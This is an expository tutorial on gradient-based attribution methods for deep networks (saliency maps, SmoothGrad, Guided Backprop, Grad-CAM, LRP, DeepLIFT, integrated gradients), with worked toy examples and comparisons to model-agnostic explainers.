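# Gradient-based attribution for deep networks, and how it compares with model-agnostic explainers when the network learns its own features

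## What is an attribution, and what changes when a network learns its own features?

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its share in the prediction. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the instructions of a computer program. Most of the interest in these methods comes from deep neural networks, which can have millions of adjustable numbers and whose reasoning nobody can work out by reading them. A doctor might use the scores to check which region of a scan led to a diagnosis, and an engineer might use them to discover that a model gets the right answers for a bad reason.

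An attribution is a list of scores with the same length as the input. For an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and a model output f(x), the attribution is a = (a₁, …, a_d). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define aᵢ as the contribution of the feature xᵢ to f(x), where a "feature" is one entry of the input. A positive score usually counts as evidence for the prediction and a negative score as evidence against it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add a baseline to the definition, which is a reference input that stands for "feature absent". They include it because people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

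Researchers also call attribution scores relevance, importance, saliency or sensitivity, and mostly mean the same thing. An attribution applies to only one prediction. The same pixel can matter a great deal in one photograph and not at all in another.

### Which output?

A classifier produces more than one number, so we must specify which one f(x) is. For each class, the network first computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With two classes and logits z₁ and z₂, the probability of class 1 is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)). Wang and colleagues allow f to be either the logit or the probability, as do Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods.

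The same method applied to the same network can correctly give different scores depending on whether it explains a logit or a probability. Suppose a file gets a malware logit of 4 and a benign logit of 1, which makes the probability of malware about 95%. Adding an instruction that lowers the benign logit to 0 and leaves the malware logit unchanged raises that probability to about 98%. An attribution of the probability should give the instruction some credit, while an attribution of the malware logit should give it none. Probabilities also flatten out near certainty. With logits of 10 and 0, adding 2 to the first changes the probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

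### Inside the network

A neural network is a long formula that a computer evaluates in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Training sets the weights. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer outputs the logits. This computation is called the forward pass. For example, a toy network might have two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two units. The first unit computes 3x₁ − x₂ − 1, which is 4, and the second computes x₂ − x₁, which is −1.

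Before those results go on to the next layer, each passes through a nonlinear function. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max{0, x}, which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with zero. In the toy network, 4 stays 4 and −1 becomes 0, so if the output is twice the first unit plus five times the second, it is 8. Which units are switched on depends on the input, so the network applies different weighted sums to different inputs. Without the nonlinear function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and adding more of them would not let the network compute anything new.

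The gradient gives the output's slope for each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Near the toy input only the first unit is on, so the output equals 2(3x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the gradient is (6, −2). Raising x₁ by 0.1 therefore raises the output by 0.6. In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere and equal the model's coefficients, and Nielsen and colleagues point out that the coefficients then serve as the attribution. In a ReLU network the slopes can change when units switch on or off. If x₂ rises from 1 to 4 in the toy network, the starting gradient implies that the output will fall from 8 to 2, but the second unit switches on along the way and the output rises to 12.

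Backpropagation is the standard way to compute a gradient in a large network. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the slope of a sequence of steps is the product of the slopes of the steps. The computer works backwards from the output, multiplying slopes along each path and adding the results where paths meet. In the toy network, the path from the output to x₁ through the first unit gives 2 × 1 × 3 = 6, and the path through the second gives 5 × 0 × (−1) = 0, because a ReLU that is off has a slope of zero. One backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs at once. Backpropagation is mainly used for training. *Deep Learning*, by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, describes it as indicating how a machine should change its internal parameters. Training uses the slope of the error with respect to the weights, whereas attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses the slope of a class score with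 respect to the input.

### Designed quantities and raw input

How useful an attribution is to a reader depends heavily on what the entries of x are. Engineered features are quantities that people chose, sometimes with great care, and wrote programs to compute. For *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features*, Smutz and Stavrou (2012) examined malicious and harmless documents by hand, proposed features, trained a classifier, inspected the documents it misclassified, and added or changed features until errors were rare. They used the number of characters in the author field instead of the author's name, because a name would tie the detector to one culprit. They dropped features related to one type of encoded image because those were too specific to a single known vulnerability.

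Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, trained a small neural network on 135 features of this kind, such as count_js, count_page and len_stream_avg. An attribution for this network is a list of 135 scores, one per feature. If count_js scores highest, an analyst immediately has a useful lead, because malicious PDFs often carry their attack in a script. The score is easy to interpret mostly because a person had already chosen to count scripts as a feature.

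A raw-input network takes in pixels, tokens, bytes or signal samples and learns its own features. McLaughlin, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues built one for Android applications in *Deep Android Malware Detection* (2017). Their software disassembles each application into instructions, keeps only each instruction's operation code (one of 218) and joins the codes into one sequence. The network then slides 64 filters along the sequence, each spanning eight instructions. The patterns the filters respond to are learned during training. Warnecke and colleagues tested a rebuilt version on data in which a single application could contain more than half a million instructions.

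One of those codes is invoke-virtual, which calls a method (a named piece of program). It appears twice within five consecutive instructions in a snippet that Warnecke and colleagues print. Whether the call sends a text message or draws a button depends on the argument, which the preprocessing has removed. The analyst therefore learns very little from a high score on invoke-virtual at some position in the sequence, at least until somebody checks the surrounding code in the application.

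Even rawer input makes this worse. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) introduced a network for Windows programs that takes the file's bytes directly, about two million of them. The paper notes that the same byte value may belong to text, machine code or an embedded image, depending on where it sits. Instructions within a function are related, but every jump and function call breaks the continuity. Whoever builds the file can also reorder whole functions without changing what the program does, so "byte 1,204,331" has no fixed meaning from one file to the next, unlike "number of pages".

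Three things change when the network learns its own features. First, there are far more inputs. An analyst can read 135 scores but not half a million, and a method that alters inputs one at a time needs half a million forward passes.

Neighbouring inputs are also strongly correlated. If you blank out one pixel on the edge of a wheel, the pixels around it still show the edge, so that pixel may look unimportant even though the edge is decisive. Engineered features can be correlated too (the PDF list contains both count_js and count_javascript), but an analyst can spot the overlap from their names.

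The last change, that meaning lies in patterns, seems to me the deepest because faster computers won't remove it. An image network typically builds up from edges to simple motifs to parts of objects, and it uses those parts to classify the image. Attribution still assigns scores to individual pixels. Treating a heat map of these scores as an explanation assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identify this assumption, without endorsing it, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on evaluating explanations. The assumption is false for eight instructions that matter only as a sequence.

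Whether a person can read an attribution depends on more than the number of features. Warnecke and colleagues also tested an Android classifier whose input has thousands of entries, but each entry is a named thing, such as a permission the application requests or a network address in its code. A long list of these is tedious but still readable.

### Weights or queries

The methods fall into two families according to the access they need. A gradient-based method uses the network's derivatives, or some modified version of the backward pass, and so needs the weights. A model-agnostic explainer only queries the model. It alters the input and infers the scores from how the output changes. LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples. Security researchers often call the two families white-box and black-box explanation.

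Access to the network sometimes determines whether to use a gradient-based or a model-agnostic explainer. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of an auditor who examines a classification service remotely and can query it but cannot access its weights. If the service returns only probabilities, the auditor cannot explain logits either. It is also common for a company to run its own malware detector on its own machine, where it has full access to the network and no reason to treat it as a black box.

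The type of model can also determine which explainer to use. The classifier that worked best for Smutz and Stavrou was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote. Its output moves in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the gradient is uninformative. A model-agnostic explainer works on a random forest exactly as it would on a neural network. But according to Warnecke and colleagues, such an explainer risks omitting valuable information contained in the architecture and weights. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice.

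### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heat map that highlighted the snow would be faithful but look wrong to anyone who knows dogs, while one that highlighted the animal's face would look right but mislead people about how the classifier made its prediction.

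The second kind of error is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than if it had looked like nonsense.

Researchers can easily measure plausibility while believing they are measuring faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that they often quantify plausibility by comparing the words a method highlights with the words people marked. That comparison rewards agreement with human expectations, which may not match how the network works. Plausibility also varies with the user's knowledge and biases, according to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022).

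An explanation can help people perform better without describing the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

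People have opinions about where the scores should fall on a photograph, so they are tempted to judge an attribution by whether it looks plausible. Hardly anyone has such an opinion about a raw input of half a million operation codes, so plausibility is less likely to mislead them, but they also have less to check the attribution against.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which guarantees that it will fail on some inputs. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of looking for one counterexample. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) is stricter and advises researchers not to claim faithfulness for deep networks at all until someone settles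 what the ground truth is. That advice is hard to follow in practice, because people will keep choosing between methods and need some grounds for the choice.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Training images are labeled with what they show, but not with why a particular network classified them as it did. People cannot supply those missing labels because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, anyone who understood the model well enough to write them would not need the explanation.

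Attribution is ambiguous even when we know exactly how the model works. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when two instructions are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either instruction drops the output to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole output. If the scores must sum to 1, half each seems fair. If we insert the instructions one at a time, the output changes only when the second is added, so the second gets all the credit. No further fact about the detector would settle which answer is right, because "share in the prediction" is not a single quantity. Wang and colleagues make the same point by noting that there are d unknown scores and only one prediction, so infinitely many lists of scores will fit.

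It is hard to test an attribution by deleting the features with the highest scores and checking whether the output falls, because a photograph with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish between the effects of altering the input, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms, which are conditions that any sensible attribution should meet. Axioms narrow the choice of methods, but Wang and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy them and still produce nothing useful.

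Linear models are one exception, because their coefficients are visible and deleting a feature does not cause strange interactions. Researchers can also construct an artificial task in which only one known part of the input carries information about the label, so they know in advance which part a network must be using if it has learned the task.

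## How does a gradient become an explanation of one prediction?

A linear model's coefficients can serve as its attribution, so one way to explain a deep network is to find the linear model that best approximates it near a single input. The gradient gives that model's coefficients. Nearly all the methods below modify either the gradient or the backward pass that produces it.

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how they differ. It has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

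h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₁)

f = 3h₁ − h₂

At the input (2, 2), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so f, the logit of some class, is 6 − 1 = 5. The unit h₁ raises the logit and h₂ lowers it.

### The plain gradient

The backward pass starts at the output, where the slope is 3 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. Both units are on, so the ReLUs leave these slopes unchanged. The slope for x₁ is 3 × 2 through h₁ plus (−1) × (−0.5) through h₂, which is 6.5. The slope for x₂ is 3 × (−1) plus (−1) × 1, which is −4. The gradient is therefore (6.5, −4), and raising x₁ by 0.1 does raise f by 0.65, from 5 to 5.65.

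*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of a class probability. One example separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species using four measurements. The gradients showed that smaller petals distinguish *Iris setosa* from *versicolor*, while larger petals distinguish *Iris virginica* from it. A single importance score for the whole dataset could not show this, because the two effects point in opposite directions. The classifier assigns each flower the most common species among its nearest labeled examples, so it has no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that.

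Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They differentiated the logit instead of the probability so that the scores of other classes would not affect the result. A colour pixel consists of three numbers (red, green and blue) and so has three slopes. They kept the largest absolute value of the three at each pixel to produce a picture called the saliency map.

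For the two-unit network the saliency map is (6.5, 4), which no longer shows that x₂ counts against the class. Whether this loss matters depends on the data. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) got clearer pictures from absolute values on ordinary photographs, and suggests that the sign there often reflects lighting. For example, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background. When handwritten digits are always white on black, however, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class.

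Simonyan and colleagues also used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from human-drawn boxes. Their network had learned only from class labels, so the result is respectable, and it shows that large slopes tend to occur near the object. It's weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because a faithful map may highlight the background, such as the snow in the wolf and husky example.

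### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, which can differ from how much that input contributes to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that produce a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into x₂. But if someone has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ for only $10,000. Multiplying each component of the gradient by its input gives these amounts.

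Gradient times input does the same for a network. In the running example, it gives (6.5 × 2, −4 × 2) = (13, −8), and the scores sum to 5, which equals f. They do so because, as long as the same units stay on, a ReLU network is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant that comes entirely from the biases. Without biases, the constant is zero and the weighted sum is the whole output.

When a network has biases, the gradient-times-input scores may not sum to its output. The toy network of the previous section had a bias of −1 in its first unit, an output of 8 at the input (2, 1) and a gradient of (6, −2). Gradient times input gives (12, −2), which sums to 10, and the bias contributes the remaining −2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes a variant called FullGrad that adds the bias contributions back. The survey also states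 that gradient times input is complete only for linear models, which is too strict, because the two-unit network without biases is not linear and its scores still sum to the output.

Multiplying the gradient by the input has two drawbacks on images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero encodes black, every pixel of a black ball on a white background gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on the ball. The product can also look sharp only because the photograph is sharp, since an edge in the picture can appear in the heat map even where the gradient has none.

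### Why raw gradients look noisy

A saliency map of a photograph usually looks like static, with bright dots roughly concentrated around the object. Part of the problem is the display. A few pixels often have far larger slopes than the rest, and the map may come out almost entirely black unless the software caps them (Smilkov and colleagues use the 99th percentile). Capping still leaves many dots that seem randomly placed.

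Smilkov and colleagues favour the explanation that the dots appear because the gradient changes sharply over tiny distances, though they acknowledge that the network may really depend on those scattered pixels. Each time a ReLU switches on or off, the gradient jumps. In the two-unit network, moving from (2, 2) to (3, 1.4) switches h₂ off and changes the gradient from (6.5, −4) to (6, −3). A large image network has so many units that an invisible change to a photograph can switch many of them at once.

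To illustrate, they gradually added noise to a photograph, stopping while it still looked identical to the original. The network classified every image correctly, but the slopes for the red, green and blue values of one pixel swung widely, even relative to the largest slope in the image. This makes the explanation plausible, although the example covers only one pixel and does not measure how much of the static comes from such swings.

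Wang and colleagues describe another hypothesis, which motivates a method called RectGrad. Irrelevant parts of an image may produce slightly positive sums inside the network, and a ReLU passes every positive sum, so the backward pass assigns these parts a nonzero slope too. RectGrad therefore blocks the backward signal at any unit where the signal multiplied by the unit's activation falls below a threshold.

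Some evidence suggests that the noise is at least partly error. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception v3, a large image network, gradient-based scores poorly predicted whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. But setting a pixel to zero is a much bigger change than a gradient describes, so wrongly predicting the direction does not prove that the slope was misleading. Another cause of error is saturation, which leaves important inputs with a slope near zero. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging gradients along a path.

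### SmoothGrad and its variants

If the slope at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points may be more informative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), where each εₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose four noisy copies of (2, 2) are (2.3, 1.9), (1.8, 2.2), (2.1, 2.0) and (3.0, 1.4). Both units are on for the first three copies, and h₂ is off for the fourth. The gradient is (6.5, −4) at each of the first three and (6, −3) at the fourth, so the average is (6.375, −3.75).

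The user chooses n and σ. For Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues liked the maps best when σ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little further change when n exceeded 50. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than the plain gradient's. These judgements are about appearance, so they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They also found that adding noise during training cleans up the maps further, but the resulting maps explain the newly trained network, not the original one.

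Sarpong and Commey show that, with enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at x is the average of f over the noisy neighbourhood of x. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a result that is not the gradient of any blurred network. Signed SmoothGrad, which omits that step, therefore gives a correct slope, but for a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

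*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes SmoothGrad's average as the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives whose weight grows with σ, and concludes that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. The proof assumes that the score has several continuous derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks. At (2, 2) in the running example, all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series would return (6.5, −4) unchanged. The average over the four copies was different because one copy was in a region where h₂ is off.

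Noise can also push an input outside its valid range. A nearly white pixel, for example, may become brighter than white, a value absent from the network's training data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the static that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such samples and puts their share as high as 12.62%. Its method adapts the sampling to the valid range. Other methods add noise to the weights (NoiseGrad) or to both the weights and the input (FusionGrad). *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats all of these methods as one family.

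SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging. In the example, it gives about (40.7, 14.3). Squaring removes the signs and makes large slopes stand out more, so the score for x₁ is almost three times the score for x₂, instead of less than twice.

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average. In the example, this gives roughly (0.05, 0.19). This ranks x₂ above x₁, the reverse of every other list so far, because crossing the boundary changes the slope for x₂ by 1 and the slope for x₁ by only 0.5. VarGrad picks out inputs whose slope is unstable, so if all four copies had stayed where both units are on, it would have given (0, 0), even though the gradient there is large. *Noise-adding Methods* proves more generally that, for smooth functions, VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives and not on the gradient.

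For every input, SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. For x₁, this is 0.047 + 6.375², or about 40.69. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore gives a high score to an input whose average slope is large, whose slope is unstable, or both.

### DeconvNet and Guided Backprop

Another way to get cleaner maps is to change how each ReLU handles the backward pass. Normally, a ReLU passes the gradient back, whether positive or negative, whenever its unit was active in the forward pass.

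Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced a different rule in the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet. To see what image pattern activates a given unit, they set all the other activations in its layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, back to the pixels. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region. To reverse these, DeconvNet records where each largest value was and returns the signal to that place. At each ReLU it sets negative signals to zero, because Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations are never negative, so their reconstruction should not be either. Simonyan and colleagues later showed that this treatment of the ReLU is the only real difference between DeconvNet and the gradient.

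DeconvNet depends on the positions recorded during max-pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built networks without max-pooling. These networks have no positions to record, so DeconvNet works poorly on them. Their alternative, Guided Backprop, combines both conditions, so a signal gets through a unit only if the unit was on and the signal is positive.

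At (2, 2) both hidden units are on. The signal arriving at h₁ is 3 and gets through. The signal arriving at h₂ is −1, so Guided Backprop sets it to zero. What reaches the inputs is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3). DeconvNet gives the same result here, but the methods separate at an input such as (1, 4), where h₁ is off and h₂ is on:

| Rule at the ReLU | Signal gets through if | Result at (2, 2) | Result at (1, 4) |
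|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the unit was on | (6.5, −4) | (0.5, −1) |
| DeconvNet | the signal is positive | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
| Guided Backprop | both | (6, −3) | (0, 0) |

Neither altered rule gives the gradient of f. At (2, 2), the list (6, −3) is the gradient of 3h₁ alone and leaves out h₂. At (1, 4), DeconvNet sends a signal through a unit that contributed nothing to the output, and Guided Backprop returns zero for both inputs although changing either one would change f.

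Wang and colleagues note that both methods fail to identify negative influence on the output. They discard the effect of units that lower the class score, so a class with the score 3h₁ − 5h₂ would get the same Guided Backprop map as f, while its gradient would be (8.5, −8). An input can still get a negative score, as x₂ does with −3, because x₂ lowers h₁ and there is no ReLU between h₁ and the input to block that.

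This may help to explain why Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that Guided Backprop produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. Smilkov and colleagues found Guided Backprop's maps the sharpest of the four methods they compared, though the method was prone to failure on uniform backgrounds. Sharpness is a poor guide to faithfulness, since Guided Backprop also failed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where its maps looked much the same after the network's weights were randomized.

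### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's maps do distinguish the cat from the dog. The method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer has produced a feature map, a small grid showing how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its filters respond to fairly abstract things, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still preserve where those things are.

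Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map, with Z positions, and y for the logit of the class. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all the positions of each map to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and removes negative values:

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the final ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class. They report that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too and located the right one less accurately.

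The Grad-CAM map is coarse. In VGG, an image network that takes 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell of the map covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Software enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, which makes it look smooth but adds no detail. The two-unit network is an extreme case. If we treat its hidden layer as two feature maps with one position each, their weights are 3 and −1, and Grad-CAM gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 for the whole input, without separating x₁ from x₂.

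Averaging the gradient can also put the highlight in the wrong place. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with activations of 1 and 3 and slopes of 4 and 0. The class score does not respond to the second position, but Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 2 and produces the map (2, 6), which scores the second position higher. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging and would give (4, 0). The problem cannot arise in networks that average each feature map and feed the averages straight to the output, because each map's slopes are then equal at every position. Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, CAM, that works only on such networks.

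Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM by using its maps from VGG-16 to draw boxes around objects. The top-1 localisation error was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on the plain gradient. As with Simonyan and colleagues' competition entry, this error measures how well the map finds the object. They also multiplied a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to get Guided Grad-CAM, a picture that is both detailed and specific to a class. The fine detail comes entirely from Guided Backprop and has all the faults described above.

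### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output score, instead of its gradient, back through the network. It treats the score as the output unit's "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. Under a conservation rule, each unit must pass down as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

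In the running example, the output unit starts with a relevance of 5. It received 3 × 2 = 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so h₁ gets 6 and h₂ gets −1. The sum in h₁ was 2, made up of 4 from x₁ and −2 from x₂. Its relevance of 6 therefore gives 12 to x₁ (4/2 × 6) and −6 to x₂ (−2/2 × 6). The sum in h₂ was 1, made up of −1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of −1 gives 1 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. In total, x₁ gets 13 and x₂ gets −8.

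These are the scores that gradient times input gave. Ancona and colleagues prove that the match is general for the most common version of the method, ε-LRP, whose rule is:

rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zⱼᵢ is the part of its sum that came from unit i, and zⱼ is the whole sum, including the bias. The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. If every nonlinearity in the network is a ReLU and ε is negligible, the scores equal gradient times input.

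The reason is that the activations cancel. Suppose the relevance arriving at a unit is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation, as it is at the top of the network. If the unit is on, its activation equals its sum zⱼ, so dividing by zⱼ cancels the activation. This leaves the slope times the weight times the activation below, which is what the chain rule gives for the next layer down. If the unit is off, its activation and relevance are both zero. The same argument then applies to each layer below.

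The inputs' relevance scores still match gradient times input when the network has biases, provided that each bias receives its own share of the relevance. In the toy network from the previous section, the first unit's relevance of 8 divides into 12 for x₁, −2 for x₂ and −2 for the bias. The input scores now sum to the output only if the bias's share is added, whereas in a network without biases the inputs receive all the relevance.

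The match depends on the ReLU. The sigmoid, an S-shaped nonlinearity, outputs about 0.5 when its input is near zero, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio of output to input is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed on networks with sigmoids, concentrating the scores on a few features. A large ε also breaks the match because it absorbs part of the relevance. Nielsen and colleagues note that only the strongest contributions then remain. The proof does not cover other LRP rules, such as one that amplifies positive contributions, or the common practice of using different rules in different layers.

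For an ordinary ReLU network, ε-LRP and gradient times input compute the same thing, so their agreement does not confirm either explanation.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also works backwards from the output, but it explains how the network's output for the given input differs from its output for a baseline input. It first runs the baseline through the network and records every unit's activation. In the backward pass, its standard "Rescale" rule replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the change in its output from the baseline divided by the change in its input.

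With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores in the running example are still (13, −8), because both hidden units start at zero and both ratios are 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches ε-LRP when a network has no biases and its nonlinearities output zero for an input of zero. Nielsen and colleagues overstate the result by describing the Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient times input without stating these conditions.

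A different baseline, (1, 3), shows why. There, the sum in h₁ is −1, so h₁ is off, while h₂ is 2.5 and f is −2.5. The difference to explain is 7.5. Multiplying the gradient at (2, 2) by the change in each input, (1, −1), gives (6.5, 4), which sums to 10.5 and is too high. The error comes from h₁. Its sum rose by 3, from −1 to 2, but its output rose by only 2, because the rise from −1 to 0 had no effect. DeepLIFT uses the ratio 2/3 for h₁ and 1 for h₂, so the scores become (4.5, 3), which sum to 7.5.

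The score for x₂ has changed sign, from −8 to 3, because lowering x₂ raises f, and x₂ at (2, 2) is higher than at the zero baseline but lower than at (1, 3). Both scores are correct for their baselines.

DeepLIFT approximates integrated gradients in a single backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found the two highly correlated on most of their networks. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies units together. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule can produce scores for such networks that do not sum to the difference in output, so Ancona and colleagues advise against using it there.

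### What the methods cost

None of these methods needs more passes when the input gets longer, whereas methods that alter the features one at a time do. Ancona and colleagues mention that one such feature-altering method can take hours for a single image.

| Method | Scores at (2, 2) | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | (6.5, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (13, −8) | 1 | 1 |
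| SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | vary with the noise | n | n |
| DeconvNet, Guided Backprop | (6, −3) | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 5 for the whole input | 1 | 1, stopping at the last convolutional layer |
| ε-LRP | (13, −8) | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | (13, −8) | 2 | 1 |

DeepLIFT needs an extra forward pass for the baseline, but only one for all the predictions that share that baseline. SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, though the copies are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. LRP and DeepLIFT once required special code for each type of layer. Ancona and colleagues showed that, for many networks, programmers can implement both in standard software by replacing the slope it uses at each nonlinearity, which takes about five lines of code.

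## Why average gradients along a path, and what does the baseline decide?

An input can be decisive for a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output is 0 at (0, 0). It rises with either input, reaches 1 when the inputs sum to 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums. At (1, 1) the ReLU is off, so the gradient is (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. By those scores neither input matters, yet the output would be 0 if both inputs were 0.

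This problem is known as saturation. The lecture slides *Propagation-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) describe a saturated model as sensitive to big changes in the input but not to small ones. Removing the inputs one at a time doesn't help either, because the output is still 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the output must change somewhere on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the slopes along that path show where.

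Integrated gradients (IG), introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (t, t) for t from 0 to 1. The ReLU is on while t is below 0.5, and the gradient there is (1, 1). After that the gradient is (0, 0), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). IG multiplies this average by each input's change from the baseline, which is 1, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

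### Why the scores add up

The formula for IG comes from splitting the total change in the output into one amount per feature. Let x′ be the baseline, and let g(t) = f(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the output at a fraction t of the way along the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change is the integral of the slope of g:

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt

By the chain rule, g′(t) is a sum over the features. Each term is the slope of f for that feature, multiplied by the rate at which the feature changes along the line:

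g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating each term separately gives the feature's score:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′), which proves completeness. They are also in the same units as the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction score while all other pairs contributed −3%. Plain slopes don't support such statements because their sum has no particular meaning.

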